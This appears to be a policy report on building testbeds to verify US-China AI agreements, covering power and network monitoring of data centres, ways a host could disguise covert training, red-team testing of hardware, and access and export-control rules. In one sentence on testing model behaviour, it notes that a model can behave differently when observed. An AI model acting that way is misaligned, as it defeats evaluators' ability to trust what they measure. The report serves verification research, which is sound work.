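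The US-China agenda on AI includes testing only for AI models, and neither government appears to have announced any joint work on verification hardware. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included this. In its account of the talks, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

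IFP wants the dialogue to prepare verification measures, but other analysts expect or want less. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls. A joint site with American chips would bring export controls back into the talks, unlike an exchange of written test procedures, such as one for memory wipes.

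The network of national AI institutes, which IFP also wants to involve, offers another route. But China was not a founding member, and the network has since dropped "safety" from its name, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Chinese researchers have formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as pivotal for China's governance of advanced AI.

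Neither government is well equipped for the work yet. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* puts the annual budget of CAISI (which it calls by the newer name CAISSI) at $15 million, against almost $90 million for AISI. IFP recommends at least $84 million for CAISI. In China, several ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to companies' models or internal records. This lack of access is a serious obstacle to testing models but a smaller one to testing hardware, because a Chinese university could attack a tap on its own servers using a freely available model.

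## The case that testbeds will settle little

The national consortium, the attacked pilot and the jointly trusted site all rest on the assumption that better evidence about verification equipment would make an agreement easier to reach. Some sceptics think governments will disagree about how much uncertainty to accept, however good the instruments are. Others expect the worst cheating to happen where nobody has installed an instrument. Still others doubt that anyone knows what the instruments should measure.

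### Seven inspections or three

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground explosions were the hardest to cover, because seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*. Intelligence might explain as many as half. For some of the rest, inspectors would have to visit the site and look for radioactive debris. In February the United States demanded seven visits a year, according to TIME's *world test ban chronology*. The Soviet Union said it might agree to two or three.

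Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues in War on the Rocks that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert. Suppose that 25 suspicious events remained, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test. Three visits would give them a 50 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven visits an 84 per cent chance. That is a large difference, but no seismologist could say whether 50 per cent was enough.

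The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to *Summary of Print Volume VII* in the State Department's official history. In July 1963 he withdrew his offer of three. The treaty that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed in August left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors on the ground.

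Better instruments had nevertheless narrowed the gap. President Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, wrote that the United States had lowered its demand from between 12 and 20 visits to between eight and ten. Foster told Soviet diplomats that it had done so as technology improved. In the example above, if better seismology had cut the suspicious events from 25 to 11, three visits would have been almost as likely to reach any particular secret test as seven were before.

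However, research results did not change policy by themselves. In July 1962, early findings from Project Vela suggested that tests might be easier to detect and identify than experts had thought. A week later, Washington told its negotiator that it had not decided to ask for fewer inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. When the Americans later reduced their demand, the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko took the cut as proof that the earlier figure was baseless, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

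A testbed could give negotiators the kind of figure Kennedy wanted in February 1963, when he asked how big a test the Soviets could hide. The handwritten notes in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* mention 10 to 30 kilotons. Foster had given separate thresholds for different rocks, from 1 kiloton in granite to between 10 and 20 in tuff, a soft volcanic rock. For AI, the equivalent would be the largest training run that a host could hide from a power meter, a network tap, or both. With those figures, negotiators could at least argue about the same risk, though they might still disagree about whether to accept it. CIA director John McCone attended the February meeting and remained convinced that the Soviets could carry out a useful series of tests without getting caught.

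People who build verification equipment are unsure how much it would sway political leaders. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by nacicankaya, reports that a workshop of about 40 people reached no clear consensus on this. Governments currently seem to think that the benefits of racing ahead outweigh the risks, and the participants did not expect verification alone to change that. They argued that the research should be done now because leaders may later become alarmed and have little time to act. A finished tool would be valuable then, even if it had persuaded nobody beforehand.

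### How more assurance can expose more secrets

Daley's main argument is that monitoring the parties have agreed to could reveal more than whether they are complying. He imagines a treaty under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size. To check it, inspectors might ask for records of how many chips each data centre has, how busy the chips are and how much traffic passes between them. From the same records, they could learn how quickly the other country can assemble computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work.

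A host worried about spying would restrict the data, which would leave the inspector less certain that the host was complying. Opponents of the treaty in the inspector's country could cite the remaining doubt to demand more access, and the host would become more worried about spying. Better software could make this worse, because a program that finds a hidden training run in the records might also reveal a laboratory's schedule of experiments. The host would have to consider what future software could extract from any records the inspector kept.

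A testbed could even give opponents new arguments. During the test-ban talks, experts knew that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity would produce a weaker seismic signal, but whether a country could hide a test this way depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating easy, and supporters stressed the difficulties. Similarly, a politician could cite an attack that worked once on two servers as proof that verification is impossible.

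Daley still wants researchers to test how much the equipment reveals beyond the agreed answer, including after repeated questions and in combination with other data. He also wants the host to be able to check what the inspector collected and kept. He notes that researchers have already measured and reduced such leaks in six small verification tasks, though not against a state.

This reply is strong because a testbed can measure both sides of the trade-off at once. One team could hide training runs while another, playing a dishonest inspector, tried to reconstruct the first team's research schedule from the meter readings. The organisers could repeat the exercise with readings taken every second, minute and hour. If the inspector could still find hidden training at a setting that concealed the schedule, both governments would be better off. If no such setting existed, they would learn that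 before negotiating over the meter. The trial could not limit what an intelligence service might infer by combining the readings with satellite images or hiring records, and Daley expects such measures only to slow the cycle of suspicion.

### Hardware that nobody has declared

A government could obey every rule in its declared data centres and train a forbidden model somewhere else. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calculates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but about a million chips would still be unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. According to the paper, a cluster that large would be hard to hide but can't be ruled out.

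Finding such clusters depends on methods that have little to do with a testbed. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators uses so much electricity that satellites may spot its power lines and cooling equipment. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. Sales records could help. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even classified programmes will probably have obtained their chips through traceable channels at some point. Baker and colleagues also suggest using records from suppliers of other specialised equipment and checking declared buildings for hidden rooms.

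Concealment is usually expensive. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country might completely hide a large data centre on the seabed once it was running, but that other countries would be much more likely to notice its construction or maintenance. Countries can also lose intelligence sources. In 1963 Foster relied heavily on intercepted communications to explain suspicious events, and McCone pointed out that the Soviets could cut off that source by building land lines.

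The best defence of testbeds is that a cheat has no need for a secret data centre if nobody can check the declared ones. Good taps and meters would force it to take on the cost and risk of building one. Their value has a ceiling, however. Let d be the chance of detecting forbidden training on declared servers, and h the chance of finding a hidden cluster. If a cheat knows both and cares only about getting caught, it will choose the safer route, so the overall chance of detection is

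min(d, h).

If h is 40 per cent, improving the equipment so that d rises from 10 to 40 per cent makes detection four times as likely. Raising d further, to 99 per cent, does not make detection any more likely unless the hidden route is too expensive for the cheat to use.

Testbed results could therefore help governments decide when to stop improving taps and spend more on intelligence. They could also show whether a host can remove accelerators from a declared server without the inspector noticing, which would be one way to supply a hidden cluster. They would help very little in finding a cluster built from chips that were never declared. IFP expects intelligence agencies to play an even larger part if governments reach a deal before the technical tools are ready.

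### Attackers weaker than a state

IFP concedes that the teams in its grand challenge could not match the best state attackers, and the same is probably true of the red team that will attack Lucid's equipment. An intelligence service can spend years on one device, recruit an employee of the company that makes it, or alter a shipment of parts. nacicankaya describes a workshop where participants discussed how easily people underestimate the cyber capabilities of great powers.

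A successful test could therefore make officials too confident. Suppose they think there is an even chance that a tap has a flaw that a state could exploit, and that a contest team would find such a flaw three times in ten. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls only to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41 per cent.

An official who read the result as "secure" would make a serious mistake, because the host might know about a flaw that the inspector had stopped looking for.

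A test that a design fails is much more informative than one it passes. If a small team with a modest budget can defeat a tap, a state almost certainly can too. Testbeds can therefore use contests and hired attackers to reject weak designs cheaply, and save the best government attackers for the designs that survive. IFP wants the US intelligence community and other leading specialists to attack its proposed verifiable data centre. That would address part of the problem, but a rival could still suspect these attackers of keeping some flaws secret.

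Daley suggests ways to make the results harder to misuse. The parties would agree in advance on what the attackers can do, disclose who pays for the test, have another team repeat it, and publish the uncertainty in the results. A panel trusted by both sides would handle the most sensitive methods in secret and release only its conclusions. Under those rules, the published result might be that five people with full physical access failed to alter a tap in ten weeks. That would justify moving the tap to a harder test, but not relying on it in a treaty.

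### No agreement on what to measure

Engineers can't say whether a tool works until they know what it has to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking limits on AI research alone. Some are for finding covert projects, while others are for monitoring declared organisations, checking how declared chips are used or limiting the spread of the technology. A tap on declared chips would do little for most of these purposes.

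The triggers for an agreement may be even harder to detect with a tap. IFP's examples of thresholds at which governments might consider slowing automated research include the pace at which models improve, an AI system's discovery of an efficient way to break widely used encryption, and the amount of harm caused by a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Inspectors would need to test models and investigate incidents to check these.

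Nuclear inspectors could often measure something physical. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which had identical first stages. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by their neutron emissions. An AI model's weights and code give no comparable sign of whether the model will escalate a conflict or disobey an order. Testing its behaviour may not reveal this either, because a model can behave differently when it is observed.

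The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects to the whole approach, calling it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the real competition is over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. But computing power is one of the few items on that list that inspectors can meter. Help Net Security proposes starting there because computing leaves a measurable footprint. The missile inspectors likewise measured a physical feature that separated banned missiles from permitted ones, rather than Soviet intentions.

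Computing power is a less stable proxy than neutrons. IFP notes that the efficiency of the main stage of training may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, in two years a developer could match today's largest permitted model with a hundredth of the computing power. Daley points out that models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by spending longer on each answer. A limit on training could therefore remain fully verifiable long after it had stopped serving its purpose.

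A testbed could track part of this decline. Each year, organisers could give teams the same small amount of computing power and measure how capable a model the teams could train with it, which would help governments decide when to lower the limit. Early trials could also show which claims are easy to check and which are practically impossible to check, so that diplomats could choose among them before making commitments. But to test a promise about how a model will behave in a war, the trials would first need a measurement that both sides accept, and nobody has one yet.

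## Whether results from a few servers hold for a large data centre

Even when both sides agree on what to measure, a testbed can measure it on only a few servers. The first configuration at Lucid Computing has 16 accelerators in two servers. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would need 12,500 such servers.

Some findings should carry over to a large data centre. If a red team can replace the firmware in one network tap, it can probably replace it in every tap of that model, and a host with 12,500 servers could repeat the attack across the whole site. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the team tested only the units it received, and a large site would need many deliveries from the factory.

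Results from tests of whether two chips give matching outputs also hold for a large data centre, as long as the software, the batch size and the division of the model among chips stay the same. The last condition is the hardest to meet on a small testbed, because a large operator may split one model among dozens of chips. If an operator used 72, for example, researchers who had tested the model on eight would have to repeat the test on that many.

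### Shared and independent errors

Lucid's target of a 10 per cent error in estimating computing from power would let a host hide the output of about 10,000 accelerators in the large data centre, but only if every server had the same error. If the errors were independent, most of them would cancel out. In general, the typical error in the total is

e × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N),

where e is the typical error on one server, N is the number of servers, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two servers (0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical). With 12,500 servers and independent errors, 10 per cent shrinks to about 0.09 per cent, or roughly 90 accelerators. But a correlation of only 0.01 leaves an error of 1 per cent, or 1,000 accelerators.

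The total error on a two-server testbed would be about 7.1 per cent in both cases, so the operators have to measure the correlation directly. They know how much computing each server really did, so they can compare the errors of each pair of servers over many runs. To measure a correlation near zero to within about 0.01, they would need about 40,000 runs with two servers, but about 330 with 16 servers, which form 120 pairs. The runs should cover different jobs, software versions and room temperatures, since any of these could push all the estimates in the same direction.

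A dishonest host can create the correlation on purpose. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out that random noise in a meter averages away if the inspector watches for long enough. The energy per operation, however, depends on choices the host makes. On NVIDIA's A100, they measured 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for the most energy-intensive 32-bit arithmetic and 0.79 for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros. Even when all the numbers were 16-bit, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two, depending on which numbers the chip was multiplying. A host could therefore do its declared work with less energy and use the energy it saved for secret work.

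A power meter alone could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. This cautious upper bound can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format. One schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed would hide at least 0.41 of capacity. If the inspector could also run further checks, such as re-running the declared work at the host's chip settings, the bound fell as low as 0.059. A host that hid work this way on all 100,000 accelerators could hide the output of 41,000 of them with the constructed schedule, and up to 5,900 under the tightest restrictions. More servers would not help the inspector, because averaging removes accidental errors but not deliberate ones.

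The team could not fix the chip's clock speed on the computer system they used, so they had to assume the effect of voltage instead of measuring it. They could have measured it on a testbed with full control of the hardware.

### Power patterns in large training runs

A small testbed can also make cheating look easier than it would be in a large data centre. About once a second, the accelerators in a large training run use less power while they exchange corrections to the model's weights. A single accelerator has no others to exchange corrections with. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that when one A100 was used for training, its 370-watt power draw varied by only a few watts. For large runs, the paper uses a published model in which power drops by about 30 per cent during each exchange.

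The synchronised signal grows in proportion to the number of accelerators, while independent fluctuations grow only with its square root. Other things being equal, the ratio of signal to fluctuations is therefore about 80 times higher with 100,000 accelerators than with 16.

The researchers' detector uses a method from sonar. It cuts a five-minute power record into 36 overlapping pieces and calculates how strongly the power pulses at each of 23 frequencies. Then it searches for a strong pulse whose frequency drifts only slowly from one piece to the next. In simulations, it found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less.

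The most effective disguise varied the amount of work between exchanges, which made the pulse irregular. It hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute records, but only 13 per cent of runs escaped detection for a whole day. In a small trial with a model of 30 million weights, training to the same standard took 93 per cent more computing with the disguise.

These are promising results, but every power record came from a simulation. The team plans a test on real multi-accelerator training and does not yet have the hardware, which a shared testbed could provide. Three assumptions particularly need checking:

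- Real inference may be more regular than the simulated kind. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of offline requests could produce a pulse like that of training.
- A host could put batteries between the accelerators and the meter to flatten the load. Some sites may install them anyway to protect the electricity grid. The inspector could respond by moving the meter to the other side of the batteries.
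- The simulated training made up at least a fifth of the AI load. On a site with 100,000 similar accelerators, that would be a run on about 20,000 of them, and a smaller run might be harder to find.

Inspectors could look for smaller runs by measuring each accelerator separately. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used the power draw of a single H200 to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy. They tested the classifier on models it had not seen. Their probe took 10 million readings a second, so 100,000 probes would produce a trillion a second. Most of the useful signal lay below 20 kilohertz, so about 40,000 readings a second from each probe might be enough, which would cut the total to 4 billion.

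Reading the chips' own sensors would avoid the probes but require trust in the host's equipment. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested this approach on 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised. Kimpson and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.2 per cent overall, but only 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest jobs when the host disguised them.

More meters also produce more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per server, 12,500 separate meters would wrongly flag about a dozen servers.

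### Cables, taps and inspectors

Many H100 servers have a separate 400-gigabit network link for each accelerator. In a data centre with 100,000 of these accelerators, taps on every link would together have to process 40 million gigabits a second at full speed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods that work on ordinary corporate networks may be infeasible at the speeds AI requires.

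Taps around larger groups of servers would record much less traffic. If each group had 1,000 accelerators and exchanged 10 gigabits a second with the outside world, taps around 100 groups would record 1,000 gigabits a second in total, 40,000 times less. But these taps would miss training that stayed inside a group. A testbed with two servers has too few links for researchers to compare these layouts.

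Equipment failures would also become routine in a large data centre. If a tap fails once in ten years on average, a testbed with 16 taps will have a failure about every seven or eight months, while a site with 100,000 will have about 27 a day. Each failure leaves a gap in the record, and a single untapped 400-gigabit cable could transfer a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights out of the site in under two seconds.

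Checking that engineers have installed every tap correctly would take a long time too. At 15 minutes a tap, 100 inspectors working 40-hour weeks would need just over six weeks. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt US data centre over $500 million during its lifetime, or about $10 million a week. Delaying the opening by six weeks for inspections would therefore cost about $60 million. The inspectors could work during construction instead, but would then have to make sure nobody moved a cable afterwards. Cankaya proposes monitoring the cabling continuously and inspecting a random sample of the most important components.

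Cankaya expects operators to accept the equipment only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For 12,500 servers at $300,000 each, those thresholds would be $375 million and $37.5 million. Researchers can use a small testbed to establish the price of each device, but will learn little from it about the cost of maintaining thousands of them.

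Researchers could study these problems by expanding the installation trials suggested earlier to 1,000 taps on ordinary servers with artificial traffic. The larger trials would measure failure rates and inspection times at a small fraction of the cost of an AI cluster.

### Different chips, and how soon they date

The H100 server is convenient to test because it is a separate box with eight accelerators and accessible network cables. NVIDIA's newer GB200 NVL72 rack joins 72 accelerators with internal links. A tap on the rack's outside connections would miss the traffic between these accelerators, and a probe may be harder to fit.

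Google's TPUs, or tensor processing units, need separate tests because they use different software and connect through Google's own network. Google has traditionally offered them mainly through its cloud, so researchers would probably need the company's help to open one up. Huawei's Ascend chips need separate tests too. Researchers could measure false alarms in recomputation with one or two servers of each type, but would need larger clusters to study power patterns and network traffic.

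A testbed for checking Chinese AI development would need American chips as well as Chinese ones. IFP describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as the best current Chinese model. It notes that the White House has said Moonshot trained the model on NVIDIA GB300s that it accessed through cloud services in Thailand. Inspectors might therefore have to examine the latest American racks in a third country.

NVIDIA introduced the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and the first Blackwell chips in 2024. At that pace, new test hardware falls a generation behind in about two years. It remains useful for much longer, because data centres keep older chips running and an agreement would have to cover them. Researchers were still publishing power studies of the A100 in late 2026.

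Some results go out of date much sooner than the chips. A software update can invalidate a measured false-alarm rate within months, while tests of a passive fibre splitter may remain valid until the links change. A testbed should therefore keep some of its old servers, repeat the recomputation tests after major software updates, and add a new rack about every two years. At $3 million a rack, the new racks would cost an average of $1.5 million a year.

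### A fully verifiable data centre

The fully verifiable data centre that IFP recommends would be the next step after testbeds and prizes. Once AIVEC's members had agreed on one complete design, a pilot would be the first good chance to find out whether the devices interfere with one another and whether staff can maintain them without creating gaps in the evidence.

IFP's proposal is unclear about the scope of the pilot. Its main description refers to frontier AI work in general, while its list of AIVEC's tasks mentions data centres for verifiable inference. Inference would be a sensible place to start, since the published recomputation tests cover it, but a pilot limited to inference would not test the power patterns of large training runs.

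The proposal also gives no price. It refers to an earlier essay from the Institute for Progress that recommends a three-year programme costing about $30 million. That programme would develop verification features built into AI chips and demonstrate a prototype in a realistic setting, after which industry would take over. $30 million would buy only 100 servers at $300,000 each, with nothing left for staff, so it would not pay for a large data centre.

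The closest published cost estimates are for a different kind of facility, one designed to protect AI models from the most capable foreign intelligence services. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a site that would divide the system into isolated parts, use one-way data links, and restrict physical access, outside connections and software changes. IFP quotes RAND's estimates as $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version. RAND says builders could use existing technology.

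These figures give a rough idea of what a specialised AI facility costs, but a verifiable data centre could cost more or less. It might save money by needing less strict isolation, but it would have to admit a rival's inspectors, accommodate their equipment and keep working as its owner changed the software. RAND says the secure facility's restrictions limit its general use. AIVEC would need a separate estimate that covered installation, maintenance and independent attacks.

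### Cluster sizes that would settle the question

AIVEC could enlarge the cluster in steps and publish a prediction before each one. If measurements on 128 accelerators correctly predicted the results on 1,000, and those predicted the results on 10,000, governments would have good reason to trust a further tenfold extrapolation for honest use. Red teams would have to repeat their attacks at each step.

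| Test hardware | What to measure |
|---|---|
| 16 servers (128 accelerators), plus one or two servers of each other chip type | Resistance to tampering; matching results; correlation between errors |
| One rack-scale system of each main type | Matching results for models split across the rack; traffic that outside taps miss |
| 1,000 taps on ordinary servers | Installation time; failures; bypassed cables that inspectors miss |
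| 1,000 accelerators on a fast network | Power patterns of real training, with and without disguise; growth of the signal with cluster size |
| 10,000 accelerators in a working data centre | False alarms, slowdown and running costs with all the equipment installed |

At $300,000 a server, the 1,000-accelerator cluster would cost $37.5 million and the larger one $375 million. AIVEC would do better to borrow existing clusters for these steps. A few weeks might be enough for the power tests, but the final trial should last months, long enough for equipment to fail.

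The last two steps would also show whether a 10 per cent error on each server averages out. If the errors are independent, the error in the total should be about 0.9 per cent with 1,000 accelerators and 0.3 per cent with 10,000. If it is still near 1 per cent with 10,000, the servers share a source of error that adding more servers will not remove.

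## Who may use, open and report on shared hardware

An owner lending 10,000 working accelerators to a consortium would want to know exactly what researchers could do to them. "Access" can mean any of six rights. Permission to run workloads lets a researcher start training or inference jobs, as any cloud customer can. Permission to attach devices lets her fit meters to the power supply and taps to the cables. Permission to open the chassis lets her probe the circuit boards, swap parts and destroy some of them. Permission to change firmware lets her alter how the machine starts and may let her falsify its attestation reports. Permission to see design files gives her the circuit diagrams, firmware source code and interface documents that manufacturers don't normally give to customers. The last right is to publish what she finds, including flaws, without anyone's permission.

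### What each party wants and fears

Chipmakers would like regulators and foreign buyers to accept their chips' reports as evidence. But someone who opens the case and probes the hardware might extract a signing key or copy part of the design, and a flaw in one donated chip probably exists in every chip of that model already sold. NVIDIA, which denied Chinese allegations in 2025 that its chips had back doors, would also worry about how foreign governments would interpret the announcement.

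AI companies want proof that competitors are keeping to shared limits, and want to know how much the equipment would slow their own jobs. They fear losing model weights, which a thief could use at once, and training methods, which a rival might infer from power and traffic records. Cloud firms care most about uptime. If a tap fails during a customer's job, the customer will blame the cloud firm and may demand compensation.

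Governments have some of the best attackers but want to keep their methods classified, and they worry about which foreigners get near the hardware. Nonprofits usually own none of the hardware and depend on their independence, because others have little reason to believe a favourable report if the donor could have stopped an unfavourable one.

The table below shows this report's own analysis of the rights each party would need for its part of the work. "Some" means only certain tasks or verification methods require the right.

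| Right | Chipmaker | AI company | Cloud firm | Government | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run workloads | Yes, to reproduce faults | Yes, to measure slowdown | Yes, to measure slowdown | Yes | Yes |
| Attach devices | Some | Some | Yes, to practise installation | Yes | Yes |
| Open the chassis | Yes, to diagnose faults | No | Some, for repairs | Yes | Yes |
| Change firmware | Yes, to test fixes | No | Some, for updates | Yes | Yes |
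| See design files | Has its own | No | No | Some | Some |
| Publish | Yes, to warn customers | Some | No | Some, to inform other governments | Yes |

Governments and nonprofits need the most rights, and they would mostly be working on hardware they don't own. Design files are the hardest to request from a chipmaker, but researchers seldom need them. Of the eight verification methods described earlier, only attestation and FlexHEG clearly depend on the chipmaker's documents. A consortium could therefore give every approved team the other five rights and release design files only to named researchers under confidentiality agreements. Those agreements should protect the contents of the files but still allow researchers to report flaws.

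### Terms at existing US programmes

Existing US programmes mostly offer only the right to use the hardware. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has dedicated AI testbeds at seven national laboratories, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of computers. Outside researchers can use some of them through the host laboratory, while others are available only to DOE's partners in government, universities and industry. At the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), researchers submit a project proposal to use machines from Cerebras, Graphcore or Groq, according to ALCF's *AI Testbed*. They can use the SambaNova machine only through an inference service.

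NERSC's *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* (2016) sets out the legal terms for non-proprietary research at a DOE supercomputing centre in Berkeley, and DOE uses much the same text across its facilities. The centre's director or DOE must approve each project, and that decision is final. A user who invents something can keep the patent by claiming it within a year of reporting the invention, but the government gets a free licence to use it. The government also gets unlimited rights to use and disclose most of the technical data the project produces.

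Each side must send the other a copy of any paper 14 days before publication, for review and comment. The laboratory cannot veto publication. However, either side can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, so a laboratory that disliked a team's findings could stop the team's next experiment.

Argonne's ALCF also asks testbed users for a draft before they submit a paper, and works with the vendors to provide feedback. ALCF's *Publication Policy* words the request slightly differently and calls this step a review. Neither version lets a vendor block a paper or sets a deadline beyond promising to respond in a timely manner. That may work well for a paper on chip speed, but a team that had found a way to forge the chip's attestation reports would need a firm date.

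Several of the NERSC terms would make verification research impossible or unattractive:

- Users must return equipment in its original condition, apart from normal wear and tear. A team that had replaced a server's firmware or drilled into a board could not do so.
- Users must compensate the laboratory and the government for damage caused by negligence or intentional misconduct. A small nonprofit could not afford to replace a $3 million rack after a careless mistake.
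- Equipment that becomes integrated into the facility becomes US government property. A Chinese laboratory would be unlikely to send a network tap on those terms.
- Users bring in trade secrets at their own risk, and DOE and the laboratory may inspect all code and data to check compliance. Few chipmakers would bring design files under this agreement, and few AI companies would bring unreleased weights.

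DOE suggests more flexible contracts for users who need substantial changes to the standard text. One is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner negotiate their own terms. A verification testbed would probably need a contract of this kind.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers time on computers that government bodies and companies provide. Its pilot programme accepted US-based researchers at US-based institutions, including universities, nonprofits and government agencies, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*. Startups needed a federal grant to apply, and individual machines could have their own eligibility rules. Projects lasted 12 months. The pilot told applicants to leave proprietary information out of their proposals because staff from several participating sites would read them. Under those rules,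 the British firm Amodo could not have applied, and an American startup planning to attack a particular chip would have had to describe the project to people from other institutions.

In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre for NAIRR. The centre will run a national portal for users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computers. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with a partner in Texas, for $35 million over five years (SDSC, 2026). AIVEC could use the same portal to handle applications, but would still have to negotiate hardware rights with each owner. A NAIRR project on a DOE machine would presumably also have to follow DOE's user terms.

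CAISI's agreements with AI developers cover models, not hardware. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed over 40 evaluations and that experts from across government may take part. The agreements support testing in classified environments. The announcement doesn't give terms for ownership or publication, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer could block publication of an unfavourable result.

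In one earlier case of disclosure, according to NIST, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security problems in their systems, and the companies then described the improvements in their own blog posts. This approach is reasonable when one company runs the system and can repair it centrally, but it is less suitable for a chip that thousands of other organisations own.

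CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source software for computing across organisational boundaries. The partners will study ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the models, data or test questions secret, and the results are meant to inform voluntary standards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The announcement doesn't cover who will own the results or control publication. The software could help a nonprofit run an approved test on a company's private model, but it wouldn't give the nonprofit the right to open a server.

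### Foreign researchers under US export rules

US export rules treat a visit, a shipment and a remote login differently. When someone in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law normally counts it as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But the regulation *§ 742.6 Regional stability* (eCFR) exempts deemed exports from the main licence requirements for advanced AI chips. A Chinese citizen at an American university could therefore probably work on an H100 server in California, and read much of its technical documentation, without a licence under that rule.

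Even with the exemption, a Chinese citizen would generally need a licence to see technology for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a recent type in which the control electrode surrounds the channel that carries the current. Design files for some future accelerators could fall into this category. Other export controls may also apply, and laboratories add their own conditions. Users covered by Argonne National Laboratory's *Acknowledgement Form* must certify that they neither work for nor receive support from anyone on the US government's consolidated list of restricted parties. "Support" includes travel money and speaking fees, so a researcher could lose access if a listed university is paying for her travel.

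Sending the hardware abroad is much harder. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any organisation headquartered in China, even if the receiving office is in another country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) also applies the rule to Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) extends it to products that contain the chips, which would include servers.

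Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the licence rule for Chinese-headquartered organisations dates from 2023 and was never suspended. Exporters had been unsure whether it still applied because BIS stopped enforcing the new requirements of a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, in 2025. A visiting Chinese team would therefore need a licence to take an H100 server home. A passive fibre splitter would fall outside this particular rule because it contains no advanced chip.

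A testbed in Britain or Switzerland could also raise export-control problems, because the regulation covers transfers within a foreign country as well as shipments between countries. Letting Chinese visitors attack an American rack under supervision might be acceptable, but giving them sole control of it for three months might count as a transfer. The organisers would need BIS to confirm what is allowed before inviting anyone.

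A Chinese team can currently use an American chip remotely more easily than it can import one. Cloud firms have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* likewise concludes that current controls do not clearly cover rented chips. A team in Beijing might therefore be allowed to run disguised training on a testbed in California. Downloading controlled firmware source code would count as an export, however, because the code would leave the country.

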